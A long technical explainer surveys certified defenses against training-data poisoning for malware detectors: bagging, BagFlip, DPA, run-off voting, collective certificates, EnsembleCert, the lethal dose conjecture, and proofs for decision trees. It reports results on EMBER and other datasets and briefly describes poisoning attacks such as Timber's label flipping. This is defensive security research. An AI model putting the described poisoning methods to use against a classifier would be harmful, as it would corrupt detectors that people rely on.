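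This kind of argument is named after the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics about telling two distributions apart. Real data has too many outcomes to list one by one, so Zhang and colleagues group them by how many altered files are in the bag and by how much closer the noisy features are to the clean versions than to the altered ones. All outcomes in a group have the same ratio. They also ignore bags with many altered files, which are very unlikely, and lower the bound slightly to compensate. On MNIST this cut the time to prepare a table of radii from 85 hours to 2, compared with 16 seconds for bagging. Training 1,000 classifiers took about 16 hours on one graphics processor with either method.

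### What the EMBER experiment found

Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 neural networks on EMBER for each setting, mostly with bags of 300 files, and used a confidence level of 99.9%. They also ran bagging with bags of 280 files, a size they chose to match BagFlip's accuracy at 5% noise. The first results, given as certified accuracy in percent, are for an attacker who can rewrite every feature of each altered file.

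| Method | No poisoning | 300 files (0.05%) | 600 files (0.10%) | 900 files (0.15%) | 1,200 files (0.20%) | 1,500 files (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, bags of 300 | 82.65 | 76.30 | 72.94 | 61.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagging, bags of 280 | 79.06 | 76.23 | 73.50 | 68.45 | 14.74 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 5% flips | 79.17 | 76.83 | 72.41 | 62.04 | 30.36 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 10% flips | 78.18 | 70.79 | 63.16 | 41.24 | 11.64 | 0 |

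With bags of 300 files, bagging's certified accuracy holds up fairly well to 900 altered training files, then falls to zero by 1,200, although the theoretical ceiling is 1,384. Certifying a verdict against 1,200 altered files takes about 987 of 1,000 votes, and apparently no correct verdict in the test set had that many.

Differences of a few percentage points between the methods may not mean anything, because the paper gives no error bars. Accuracy without poisoning fell by 3.6 points when the bags shrank from 300 files to 280, which seems too large a drop for 20 fewer files per bag.

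The second set of results is for an attacker who can change only one feature in each altered file. Bagging's certificate does not use this restriction, so its radii are the same as before.

| Method | No poisoning | About 400 files (0.07%) | About 800 files (0.13%) | 1,200 files (0.20%) | About 1,600 files (0.27%) | About 2,000 files (0.33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, bags of 300 | 82.65 | 75.11 | 66.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
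| Bagging, bags of 280 | 79.06 | 75.32 | 70.19 | 14.74 | 0 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 5% flips | 79.17 | 75.93 | 69.30 | 57.36 | 0 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 10% flips | 78.18 | 69.40 | 62.11 | 41.21 | 13.89 | 1.70 |

BagFlip is clearly better here at 1,200 files, with 57.36% compared with 14.74% for the better version of bagging. With 10% noise, it also exceeds bagging's limit of 0.23%, but only for a small share of the test files.

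### When noise helps and when it hurts

Noise damages the data that the base classifiers learn from, and its benefit depends on how many features the attacker can change. When noise flips 5% of feature values, a single changed feature is 19 times as likely to keep the attacker's value as to return to the original, so noise sometimes undoes the change. If the attacker has changed hundreds of features, noise will almost never restore them all, and the guarantee is practically no stronger than with bagging alone.

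On MNIST, when attackers could change one pixel per image, BagFlip with 20% flips certified 24.23% of test images with 2.0% of the training images (1,200) poisoned, while bagging certified none. When attackers could rewrite whole images, bagging did better at every attack size at which it certified anything. Bagging overtook BagFlip when attackers could change about eight pixels per image. Noise was also a poor defense against changed labels, because a label is a single value that the attacker can replace completely, and flipping labels at random made the classifiers less accurate.

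EMBER is an exception, because at 1,200 files BagFlip beat bagging even when the attacker could rewrite every feature. Noise can't hide changes that large, so the advantage must come from the votes, which were more often close to unanimous. Perhaps the noise kept the small networks from fitting quirks of their own 300 files. Zhang and colleagues report the effect but don't explain it.

The first table is more relevant to malware because it is hard to change just one of EMBER's features by editing a program. Adding an imported function, for example, also changes the file's size and byte counts, though some of those changes may disappear when each feature is reduced to two values. BagFlip's certificates in both tables assume that the attacker modifies existing files without changing their labels. Jia and colleagues' theorem also covers changed labels and inserted files, so plain bagging is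 a better fit for a public feed.

All of these detectors are much less accurate than an ordinary one. In PECAN, an undefended neural network classified 98.37% of EMBER's clean test files correctly, even though some of its training files were poisoned, so bagging lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points before any attack. Some of that loss may come from reducing each feature to two values, and the rest from training each network on 300 files. Accuracy also combines missed malware with false alarms, and false alarms matter far more to an operator.

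### Random forests on Contagio

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Contagio, the smaller collection of PDF files, with random forests as base classifiers. A random forest is itself a vote among decision trees, but the certificate counts each forest as one vote.

Each bag held only 30 of the 6,000 training files, which raises the ceiling to 2.28% of the training set, or 137 files. The correction for sampling error lowers it to about 130. Although the percentage is ten times as high as for EMBER, an attacker would need only about a tenth as many files to exceed any possible certificate.

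The paper's appendix presents the results as curves, which cover attacks of up to about 120 files (2%) when the attacker can change every feature and about 350 files (5.8%) when the attacker can change only one feature per file. The results resemble those on MNIST more than those on EMBER. Bagging did better against arbitrary changes, while BagFlip did better against large attacks that changed one feature per file.

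### DPA on the same data

Recent work on certified malware detection has mostly addressed evasion, in which the attacker changes the scanned file but not the training data. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) and *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) are two examples.

The main later result on poisoning comes from a comparison in PECAN. Zhang and colleagues trained DPA with 3,000 parts on a version of EMBER in which 0.1% of the training files carried a backdoor. They tested it on clean files, making this a trigger-less test. DPA classified 79.06% of the test files correctly with a radius of at least 600 modified files (0.1% of the training files). It abstained on another 5.20% because it could not certify a verdict at that radius.

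The remaining 15.74% of verdicts were certified but wrong. An operator who took the certificate as a sign that a verdict was correct would have trusted about one wrong verdict for every five correct ones.

At the same attack size, bagging reached 72.94%, compared with DPA's 79.06%, but the experiments differed. DPA used three times as many base classifiers, so scanning a file takes about three times as much work, and bagging had to use simplified features. Bagging can also certify against more modified files. With 3,000 parts, DPA cannot certify anything beyond 750 modified files (0.125%), while bagging still certified 61.78% of the test files at 900.

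The order reverses, with DPA ahead of bagging, when an attacker can only upload new files, as is usual with a public feed. The same DPA radius covers 1,200 insertions (0.2% of the original training set), so DPA's certified accuracy is 79.06% at that size too. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate bagging's radii for insertions. Under Jia and colleagues' formula, withstanding 1,200 insertions takes the same vote share as withstanding about 1,056 modifications, so bagging's certified accuracy would lie between zero and 61.78%.

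## Can the same data be made to certify more, and is there a limit?

DPA and bagging base their guarantees on vote counts and worst-case assumptions about everything else, so the guarantees are probably too small. Several later methods get larger guarantees from the same training data by replacing some of those assumptions with facts about the trained models. Most tests of these methods used image datasets with ten or more classes, and part of the gain disappears when a detector has only two.

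### Overlapping parts

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* proposes Finite Aggregation, which splits the data into *k* × *d* smaller parts instead of DPA's *k* and trains *k* × *d* base classifiers, each on *d* parts. Each classifier still trains on 1/*k* of the data. A planted file lands in one part and reaches *d* classifiers, which still cast 1/*k* of the votes.

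The gain comes from checking how those *d* classifiers vote. Some of them already vote against the winner, so the attacker gains nothing by controlling them. With two classes, if *d* classifiers use a small part and a share *p* of them vote for the winner, a planted file in that part can shift only *p* × *d* votes instead of all *d*. The attacker will pick the parts where *p* is highest, so the proof adds up the largest values.

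This works with two classes, but it helps least in the cases where a detector most needs it. The table assumes *k* = 3,000, a benign verdict, and votes scattered at random over the small parts. The last column is an upper bound for any *d*, because the parts the attacker chooses are at least as useful as the average part.

| Share of votes for the winner | DPA radius | Finite Aggregation, *d* = 16 | Ceiling for any *d* |
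|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | about 330 | 500 |
| 75% | 750 | about 770 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,333 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

At 90% agreement, about 8,900 of the 48,000 small parts would feed only classifiers that vote for the winner. The attacker needs 1,200 of them, so the overlap does not help.

The image results are similar. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, certified accuracy rose from 46.44% to 50.31% at 10 insertions or deletions, but only from 19.36% to 19.93% at 20. Training and scanning both take *d* times as much computation as with DPA, and the gains don't seem worth that for a malware detector.

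### A second round of voting

With many classes, some of DPA's base classifiers may vote for neither of the two leading classes, and DPA then ignores how they score those two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every base classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose 100 base classifiers sort a trojan into one of three malware families. Family A gets 45 votes, B gets 35 and C gets 20, and A wins ties. DPA's radius is 5. In the run-off, 15 of C's voters prefer A and five prefer B, so A wins by 60 to 40. The attacker now has three ways to change the result:

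- B can beat A in the run-off, which takes at least 11 changes.
- B and C can both overtake A in the first round, which takes at least 13.
- C can overtake B in the first round and then beat A in the run-off. If 65 classifiers prefer A to C, the second step alone takes at least 16.

The cheapest route needs 11 changes, so the radius doubles to 10.

In a detector that only separates malicious from benign, both classes always reach the run-off. Each classifier then repeats its first vote, because the class it scored highest overall is also the higher-scoring of the two, so the formula becomes identical to DPA's. A run-off therefore cannot help decide whether a file is malware, though it could help a vendor name the malware's family. On images, it raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST and 3.18 on a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, with no extra training.

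A reviewer of the paper suggested another improvement that does carry over. The operator trains several models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores into one vote. A planted file still affects only one vote, so DPA's proof is unchanged, and the votes depend less on randomness in training. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, 16 models per part and 500 changes, this method combined with a run-off certified 44.81% of test images, compared with 31.97% for Finite Aggregation with the same amount of training computation. The run-off added at most 3.49 points to the averaged models on MNIST, so averaging alone beat Finite Aggregation by at least nine points.

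The paper's largest gain, about 27 points on CIFAR-10, is harder to interpret. It appeared when Rezaei and colleagues increased the number of models per part from 16 to 32, which hardly changed the traffic-sign results.

### Bounding the damage to a whole batch of files

Certified accuracy treats each scanned file as if the attacker had designed the poison for that file alone. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set, and it may not be able to change every vulnerable verdict at once. Three base classifiers and three malicious files are enough to see this:

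| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | malicious | malicious | benign | malicious |
| File B | benign | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| File C | malicious | benign | malicious | malicious |

One planted file can give the attacker control of one classifier. Any of the three verdicts could change, so none has a per-file certificate at radius 1. But controlling classifier 1 can change only the verdicts on A and C, and controlling either of the other two classifiers also leaves one verdict unchanged. At least one of the three verdicts is therefore safe, although nobody can say in advance which.

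Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, call this a collective certificate. They compute it by searching for the set of base classifiers that would let an attacker change the most verdicts by controlling them. This search is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. For large batches, they split the files into groups, find the worst case for each group and add the results. The resulting bound is weaker but still valid.

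The same paper introduces hash bagging, which replaces bagging's random draws with hash functions. Each hash function divides the training set into separate parts, as in DPA, and the operator can add hash functions to get more base classifiers. Each file helps train at most one classifier per hash function. In the EMBER setting with 1,000 bags of 300 files, an attacker who knew bagging's random draws could affect half of the bags with about 150 files. With hash bagging, even an attacker with full knowledge would need 500.

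Adding hash functions doesn't raise the limit, however, because each one adds votes but also lets every planted file affect another vote. In the image tests, robustness was highest when each training sample went into exactly one part, as in plain DPA.

Two of the test datasets, Bank and Electricity, resemble malware features more than images do, since both are tables of records with two classes. Chen and colleagues trained 20 base classifiers on each, using about 35,000 training records, and tested 10,000 verdicts:

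| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Verdicts without a per-file certificate | Most verdicts one attack can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 142 | 85 |
| Electricity | 4 | 539 | 392 |
| Bank | 1 | 401 | 282 |
| Bank | 4 | 4,222 | 4,032 |

The collective bound helps on both datasets, but on Bank the benefit nearly vanishes at four changes. The attacks are also tiny, at about 0.01% of the training set.

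A collective certificate suits an operator concerned with total damage across a stream of files. An operator who counts only benign files, for example, could bound the number of new false alarms that one attack can cause. Like a bound on average error, the certificate doesn't protect against a malware author who needs one particular trojan to get through.

### Measuring how many labels it takes to turn a classifier

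All of these methods treat a base classifier as a black box and use only its vote, so they have to assume that one bad sample is enough to control it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for attackers who change only labels. Its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels in each part the attacker would have to flip to change the vote of the classifier trained on that part.

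If nine of 11 base classifiers vote "malicious", an attacker has to turn four of them to change the verdict. The black-box certificate assumes that this takes four flipped labels, so the radius is 3. But if the four easiest classifiers to turn need one, three, four and six flips, the attack takes 14 flips and the radius is 13.

With two classes, the operator only has to sort these numbers and add up the smallest. With more classes, switching a vote to the runner-up closes the gap by two, and switching it to any other class closes it by one, so finding the mix with the smallest total is harder. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that this is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve here in time proportional to the square of the number of parts.

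The hard part is finding out how many flips each classifier can withstand. For this they developed a second method, ScaLabelCert, which relies on a mathematical result about very wide neural networks. As the layers of a network grow towards infinite width, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel machine, a much simpler model that judges a file by its similarity to each training file. Mohgaonkar and colleagues choose a version in which every training file has equal weight whatever the labels are. The verdict on a file *x* is then the sign of

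*y*₁*Q*(*x*₁, *x*) + *y*₂*Q*(*x*₂, *x*) + … + *y*ₙ*Q*(*x*ₙ, *x*),

where *y* is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a benign one, and *Q* measures similarity as the wide network would.

Suppose the verdict is "malicious" and five training files contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −2 to the sum, for a total of 8. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping one of the 3s lowers the total to 2, and flipping the other lowers it to −4, which changes the verdict. Flipping the largest contributions first always takes the fewest flips, so for two classes this gives the exact number needed to change the verdict.

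Among correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, so it certified 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the base classifiers. A black-box certificate with 10 parts could certify at most five. The difference was larger on MNIST, where the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

Splitting the data may even be counterproductive here. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still certified some images at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. In a two-class test on handwritten ones and sevens, a single model still had close to 80% certified accuracy at an attack size where the best ensemble had none.

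These results depend on base classifiers whose predictions are hard to change by flipping labels. The CIFAR-10 medians come from models trained with strong regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a model follows individual labels. With weak regularisation, a few flipped labels could change a classifier's prediction, and splitting the training data into more parts gave larger guarantees, as it does in DPA.

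The guarantee is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output differs from the kernel machine's by an amount that shrinks slowly as the network gets wider, so a close verdict might not be safe. An operator could avoid this by using the kernel machine itself as the detector. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried EnsembleCert on finite linear networks, using a different method to bound the number of flips, and it still beat the black-box certificate. The calculations were so slow that the researchers tested only small numbers of parts.

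The more serious limitation for malware detection is that EnsembleCert covers only label flips. Like SS-DPA, the DPA variant for changed labels, it assumes the files themselves can be trusted, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who uploads new files to a public feed.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on any defense. If even the best learning algorithm needs at least *n* clean samples to classify a given file reliably, the conjecture is that a training set of *N* samples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Beyond that, an attacker who knows what clean data look like could reduce any learning algorithm to guessing about that file.

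Roughly, if *N*/*n* samples are poisoned, a random selection of *n* samples contains one poisoned sample on average, so an algorithm isn't guaranteed enough clean data. Wang and colleagues also give a more precise argument, which a malware example can illustrate.

A family of programs might make up one in 10,000 files in a feed and resemble nothing else. Consider two cases that differ only in whether the family is malicious or harmless. An algorithm can tell them apart only by seeing labelled members of the family, so it needs on the order of *n* = 10,000 samples. A training set the size of EMBER's, with *N* = 600,000 files, would contain about *N*/*n* = 60 members. If an attacker changes those 60 labels, the training set looks exactly as it would in the other case, and no algorithm can determine whether the family is malicious.

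Wang and colleagues prove both halves of this argument for any two such worlds. The closer the worlds are, the more samples it takes to tell them apart and the fewer changes it takes to disguise one as the other. The general claim remains a conjecture because they don't prove that every task needing *n* samples has a second world this close to it. They prove the full claim for three idealised tasks. In the first, each class has a single possible input. In the second, knowing one input's label doesn't help predict any other's, so the algorithm can only memorise. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points (an isotropic Gaussian) about an unknown centre. Real malware data fit none of these exactly, though an isolated family comes close to the memorisation task.

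If the conjecture holds, DPA is already as good as any defense up to a constant factor. With parts of *n* files there are *N*/*n* base classifiers, and 90% agreement gives a radius of 0.4 × *N*/*n*. For 600,000 training files:

| Clean samples needed, *n* | *N*/*n* | Share of the training set | DPA radius at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,000 | 0.5% | 1,200 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 0.05% | 120 |
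| 10,000 | 60 | 0.01% | 24 |

The *N*/*n* column gives only an order of magnitude, because the conjecture doesn't specify the constant. As with bagging's ceiling, collecting more data would raise the counts but not the percentages. The value of *n* also differs from file to file, so a defense that protects verdicts on common malware may do little for a rare family, which a targeted attacker can choose.

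*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a related limit for two-class tasks in which some rule of a known type classifies everything correctly. The attacker sees the target file and then replaces a share *η* of the training set. The lowest achievable error rate is proportional to *d* × *η*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible that type of rule is.

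For linear rules on EMBER's 2,351 features, *d* is 2,352. Ignoring the unknown constant, the limit becomes useless at a poisoning rate of about 0.04%, or 255 files. But the theorem describes the hardest possible data, and EMBER is evidently easier, since DPA certified 79.06% of verdicts on it with 600 modified files.

Noisy labels make the limit worse. When no rule fits all the data, the extra error caused by poisoning grows with the square root of *d* × *η*, according to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025). If *d* × *η* is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, ten times as large. Only an algorithm that makes random choices can achieve even this rate. Hanneke and colleagues had shown earlier that, on some tasks, an attacker can force any deterministic algorithm to at least twice the best rule's error. Malware labels come from antivirus products that disagree, so the noisy case is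 probably more realistic.

These limits apply to an attacker who targets one file at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that the lethal dose conjecture may overstate what an attacker can do to many files at once, since different files may need different poison. Collective certificates also exploit this.

### Learning from fewer samples

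If *N*/*n* is the limit, large improvements have to come from base classifiers that need fewer samples. Wang and colleagues tested this by improving the data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) for DPA's base classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the operator could split the training set into twice as many parts. The attack size that DPA could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

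They also examined nearest-neighbour defenses, which had appeared to beat DPA when the operator could accept low accuracy. Those defenses compared images using hand-designed features that already captured much of what matters for classifying them. DPA did about as well when its base classifiers used the same features.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports a similar benefit from letting base classifiers also learn from unlabelled data. On citation networks, where splitting the labels had sharply reduced accuracy, this generally restored it to 70–80%. When the attacker could also change the links between papers, the data could usefully be split into only about ten parts, and almost no predictions stayed certified after a single change.

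Data augmentation is harder for malware because a random change to a program can break it or alter what it does. A more promising approach may be to train a shared feature extractor on files the operator already trusts and then fit each base classifier on top of it. DPA's guarantee still holds if the shared data are clean. If the shared extractor cut the number of files each classifier needs from 200 to 100, an operator could double the number of parts and raise DPA's ceiling on EMBER from 1,500 insertions to 3,000, or 0.5% of the training set.

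## What can be guaranteed for decision trees and tree ensembles?

DPA and bagging work with any base classifier, but all the EMBER results so far come from neural networks. Many malware detectors use decision trees instead, because trees do well on tabular data with mixed feature types. Anderson and Roth's baseline model for EMBER is an ensemble of trees.

A decision tree passes each file through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it imports more than 50 functions. Training starts with all the files, picks the test that best separates malicious from benign ones, splits the files into two groups and repeats this within each group. The final groups are the leaves, and a file that reaches a leaf gets the majority label of the training files there. A random forest takes a vote among many trees trained separately. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to reduce the errors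 of the earlier ones, and adds up their scores.

### How one file can change a tree

A common way to choose a test is by its information gain. If a share *p* of a group's files is malicious, the group's entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with only one label. The gain is the group's entropy minus the average entropy of the two smaller groups, weighted by their sizes.

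*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives a small example that carries over to malware. Suppose a test sends four malicious files and one benign file to the left, and two malicious and four benign files to the right, for a gain of 0.16. If an attacker relabels one of the malicious files on the left as benign, the gain falls to 0.05, and the algorithm would instead choose another test with a gain of 0.10. That test divides the files differently, so the algorithm would have to rebuild everything below that point.

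Flipping one label rarely changes the first test in a tree, because that choice depends on the whole training set. Tests further down depend on fewer files and are easier to change. Calzavara and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called Timber. It identifies which labels could change which tests, retrains only the affected branch for each candidate, and flips the label that does the most damage. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered a random forest's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase, an email dataset, and from 0.88 to 0.39 on Musk2, a molecule dataset. The attacker in these tests knew all the training data and the model's settings.

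### Why a forest's own votes prove nothing

A random forest takes a majority vote, but its trees share too much data for that vote to provide a certificate. Each tree usually trains on a random sample as large as the training set, drawn with replacement, so each file appears in the samples of about 63% of the trees. The proof for bagging relies on the worst-case assumption that a planted file controls every tree it reaches. Since 63% of the votes is enough to change any verdict, the certified radius is zero even when the trees are unanimous.

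Boosted ensembles are harder to certify with this kind of proof because a planted file can change the first tree, which changes the errors that the second tree learns from, and so on through the sequence. The trees also contribute scores of different sizes instead of one vote each, so there is no simple limit on how much a changed tree can affect the ensemble's output.

A certificate for trees therefore needs either smaller training samples or an analysis of how trees learn.

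### Following every tree the poison could produce

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that analyses the learning process without changing the learning algorithm. Given a training set that may contain up to *n* planted samples, Antidote considers every set that could remain after removing them. If the trees learned from these sets would all classify the scanned file the same way, that classification is certified against up to *n* insertions.

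In the introductory example, the training set has 13 points, each with one number and a colour, black or white. The best test is whether the number is at most 10. Seven white points and two black points pass it, so the tree classifies the number 5, which also passes, as white. Removing up to two points gives 92 possible training sets. Training a tree on each would be feasible here, but not for a training set of realistic size.

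Antidote avoids this by working with ranges. Whichever two points are missing, the same test remains a best choice, and the white share among the points that pass it lies between 5/7 and 1. This is always more than half, so the verdict is certain. When several tests could come out best, Antidote keeps all of them. It follows only the branches the scanned file could take, so it doesn't need to represent whole trees.

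The ranges can be wider than the true ones, so Antidote may fail to certify a verdict that is safe. It loses the most precision when two different tests are possible and it merges the groups they lead to. In one example in the paper, merging raises the allowance from one missing sample to five. Antidote can keep the possibilities separate instead, but their number grows quickly.

Drews and colleagues tested trees one to four levels deep on three small medical and botanical datasets and on the 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. For 38 of 100 test images, a tree of depth 2 provably gave the same answer with up to 64 planted images (0.49% of the training set). These proofs took about 800 seconds each on average. For one image, the guarantee held with up to 192 planted images (1.5%).

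Bagging did much better on the same task, but it changes how the classifier learns. Antidote's proofs are still useful to someone who wants to keep an ordinary decision tree, for example because people can read its rules.

### Deleted samples and flipped labels

Antidote covers only insertions. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends it to missing samples, wrong labels and combinations of these. The paper mainly addresses biased data about people, but the mathematics is the same whether a label is wrong because of prejudice or sabotage. Missing samples are harder to handle than planted ones because the lost data could have been anything, so there can be infinitely many possible training sets. Ranges can still cover all of these sets because only the counts in each group matter.

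The table shows the share of test records whose verdict Meyer and colleagues could certify against flipped labels. This share includes wrong verdicts, which certified accuracy excludes.

| Dataset | Training records | Tree depth | 0.1% of labels flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1.0% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5% (about 1 label) | 92.1% (about 5) | 7.1% (about 13) |
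| COMPAS (criminal records) | 4,629 | 1 | 71.5% (about 5) | 20.6% (about 19) | 3.0% (about 46) |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 2 | 72.9% (about 33) | 34.8% (about 130) | out of memory |

The COMPAS results are poor even though the tree has only one test. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the data, since even the best test separates the two classes badly and a few changes can make another test look better. Flipped labels do more harm than missing records. On Drug Consumption, 85.1% of predictions were still certified with 1% of the records missing.

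### Why these proofs stay small

None of these datasets contains malware, and the trees are far simpler than a working detector. Depth is one obstacle, because running time rises steeply with it. On a black-and-white version of the digit task with 64 planted images, Antidote's more precise mode took 0.5 seconds per image at depth 2, 32 seconds at depth 3 and 933 seconds at depth 4.

The allowance for poison also has a larger effect deeper in the tree, because Antidote has to assume that all 64 planted images could lie on the path it is following. If each test halves the data, four tests leave about 813 of the 13,007 images, and 64 is 8% of those, compared with 0.5% of the full set.

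Features with many possible values add further difficulty, because removing samples changes which thresholds the algorithm would consider. With greyscale pixels and trees of depth 3, every attempt ran past the one-hour limit, even at 0.05% poisoning (about six images). Compared with this image dataset, EMBER has 46 times as many training samples and three times as many features, many of which have a wide range of values.

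Certifying a forest would require proofs for many trees. If Antidote certified the votes of more than half of them against 64 insertions, 64 insertions wouldn't change the forest's verdict either, provided they didn't alter the trees' random choices. But forests usually contain deep trees, which Antidote handles worst.

Antidote is feasible for a single tree only because it can certify the tree by following just the scanned file through it. Boosting removes this shortcut. To certify the second tree in a boosted sequence, Antidote would also have to track how the first tree might score every training file, because those scores determine what the second tree learns. The possibilities would multiply with each of the dozens or hundreds of trees that follow.

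As of late 2026, there appears to be no published poisoning certificate for an ordinary boosted-tree model. Recent work that analyses the learning process covers other models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) derives certificates for models trained by gradient descent, and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates how few changed labels would alter a linear classifier's prediction. Attack research has the same gap, since Calzavara and colleagues also left boosted trees to future work.

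### Putting whole ensembles inside the partitions

An operator can still get a certificate for boosted trees by using DPA to train a complete boosted model on each part of the data. The dependence between trees doesn't invalidate the certificate, because each boosted model is a single base classifier with one vote. The Contagio experiment used random forests in a similar way under bagging. Training on small parts would reduce accuracy, as it does for neural networks.

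Partitioning could also make direct proofs more practical. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests combining its certificates with voting methods, which should also work for trees. If Antidote proves that the tree in one part withstands two insertions, the attacker needs at least three to change that vote. The operator could add up the smallest such numbers, as in EnsembleCert, but the result would also cover new files, which EnsembleCert's does not. However, at depth 3, Antidote averaged 26 seconds per proof on a cancer dataset with 456 training records and 30 features. At that speed, 3,000 trees would take almost 22 hours for each scanned file.

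Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested an arrangement that needs much less computation, with 3 to 21 random forests, each trained on a separate part of the data. One of their four datasets is a proprietary collection of Android apps, with 11,607 for training and 2,901 for testing after class balancing. Each feature counts how often an app made a particular sequence of three system calls, so an app has to be run before it can be classified.

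The attacks were random and untargeted. Flipping labels did by far the most damage, while random changes to the features barely affected even a single forest. These are the accuracies on the Android data, in percent:

| Labels flipped | One forest | 3 forests | 9 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| 10% (1,161) | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| 20% (2,321) | 92.2 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
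| 30% (3,482) | 82.8 | 91.4 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| 35% (4,062) | 76.3 | 84.0 | 93.7 | 96.2 |

Splitting the data clearly helps here, and it lowers accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points when there is no attack. The forests probably make different mistakes in response to the randomly flipped labels, and the vote cancels out many of those mistakes. The benefit can't come from DPA's mechanism of confining each bad sample to one vote, because with thousands of random flips, every forest trains on about the same share of wrong labels. An attacker who chose the labels carefully could cause the forests to make the same mistakes.

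Even if all 21 forests agree, DPA's formula gives a certified radius of at most 10 flipped labels, or 0.09% of the training set. The smallest attack in the table is more than 100 times as large.

Calzavara and colleagues tried a similar defense against their own targeted label flips. They trained up to 40 base classifiers with hash bagging and chose the settings that worked best. With 10% of labels flipped, the defense fully restored the F1 score on an easy cancer dataset, from 0.72 to 0.97. On Musk2, it raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.50, compared with 0.88 on clean data. So the good results against random flips do not carry over reliably to an attacker who knows the data.

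### A problem with equal-sized parts

Anisetti and colleagues added a step to the usual hash assignment. They group the samples by the remainder of an MD5 hash, then assign each group's samples to the forests in turn, so that every forest gets the same number from each group. A sample's forest therefore depends on how many others came before it, which violates DPA's condition for insertions and deletions.

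Suppose there are three forests, and six files *a* to *f* fall in the same group. An attacker gets a file *x* in ahead of them:

| | Forest 1 | Forest 2 | Forest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | *a*, *d* | *b*, *e* | *c*, *f* |
| After inserting *x* | *x*, *c*, *f* | *a*, *d* | *b*, *e* |

One insertion has changed the training data of all three forests. Files added only at the end would do less harm, but deleting an early file shifts the rest in the same way. Altering a file's features can move it to another group, which changes both groups. By Gosch and colleagues' theorem, the operator would have to divide the radius by the number of forests that one change can affect. With 21 forests, the maximum radius is 10, so if one change can affect them all, the result is less than one and the guarantee doesn't cover even a single change.

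Flipped labels are different because the hash uses only the feature values, so changing a label leaves every sample in place and affects one forest. The guarantee therefore holds for up to 10 flips, as long as training is repeatable and no earlier step uses the labels. The Android experiment did use the labels earlier, to select the 1,000 of 25,802 features that best separated the two classes. The researchers did this before adding the poison, but the same step in a live pipeline would void the guarantee.

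The dealing step also achieves little. Assigning the Android apps by hash alone would give each of the 21 forests about 553 of them, typically within about 4%, and the proof would still hold for all kinds of changes.

### Robustness to evasion is a separate property

Research on "robust trees" often addresses something other than poisoning. For example, cost-aware training, as in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), aims to make a tree ensemble withstand changes to the file it scans. It takes the training set as given and does not limit how much poisoned samples can affect the model.

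*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) creates altered copies of training samples designed to fool a boosted-tree model, then retrains the model with these copies added, which enlarges the training set by 25%. On a phishing dataset, this raised the robustness score of XGBoost, a popular boosting program, from 0.372 to 0.755 against one type of evasion attack. If the original data contained planted samples with false labels, the same procedure could copy those too and strengthen their influence.

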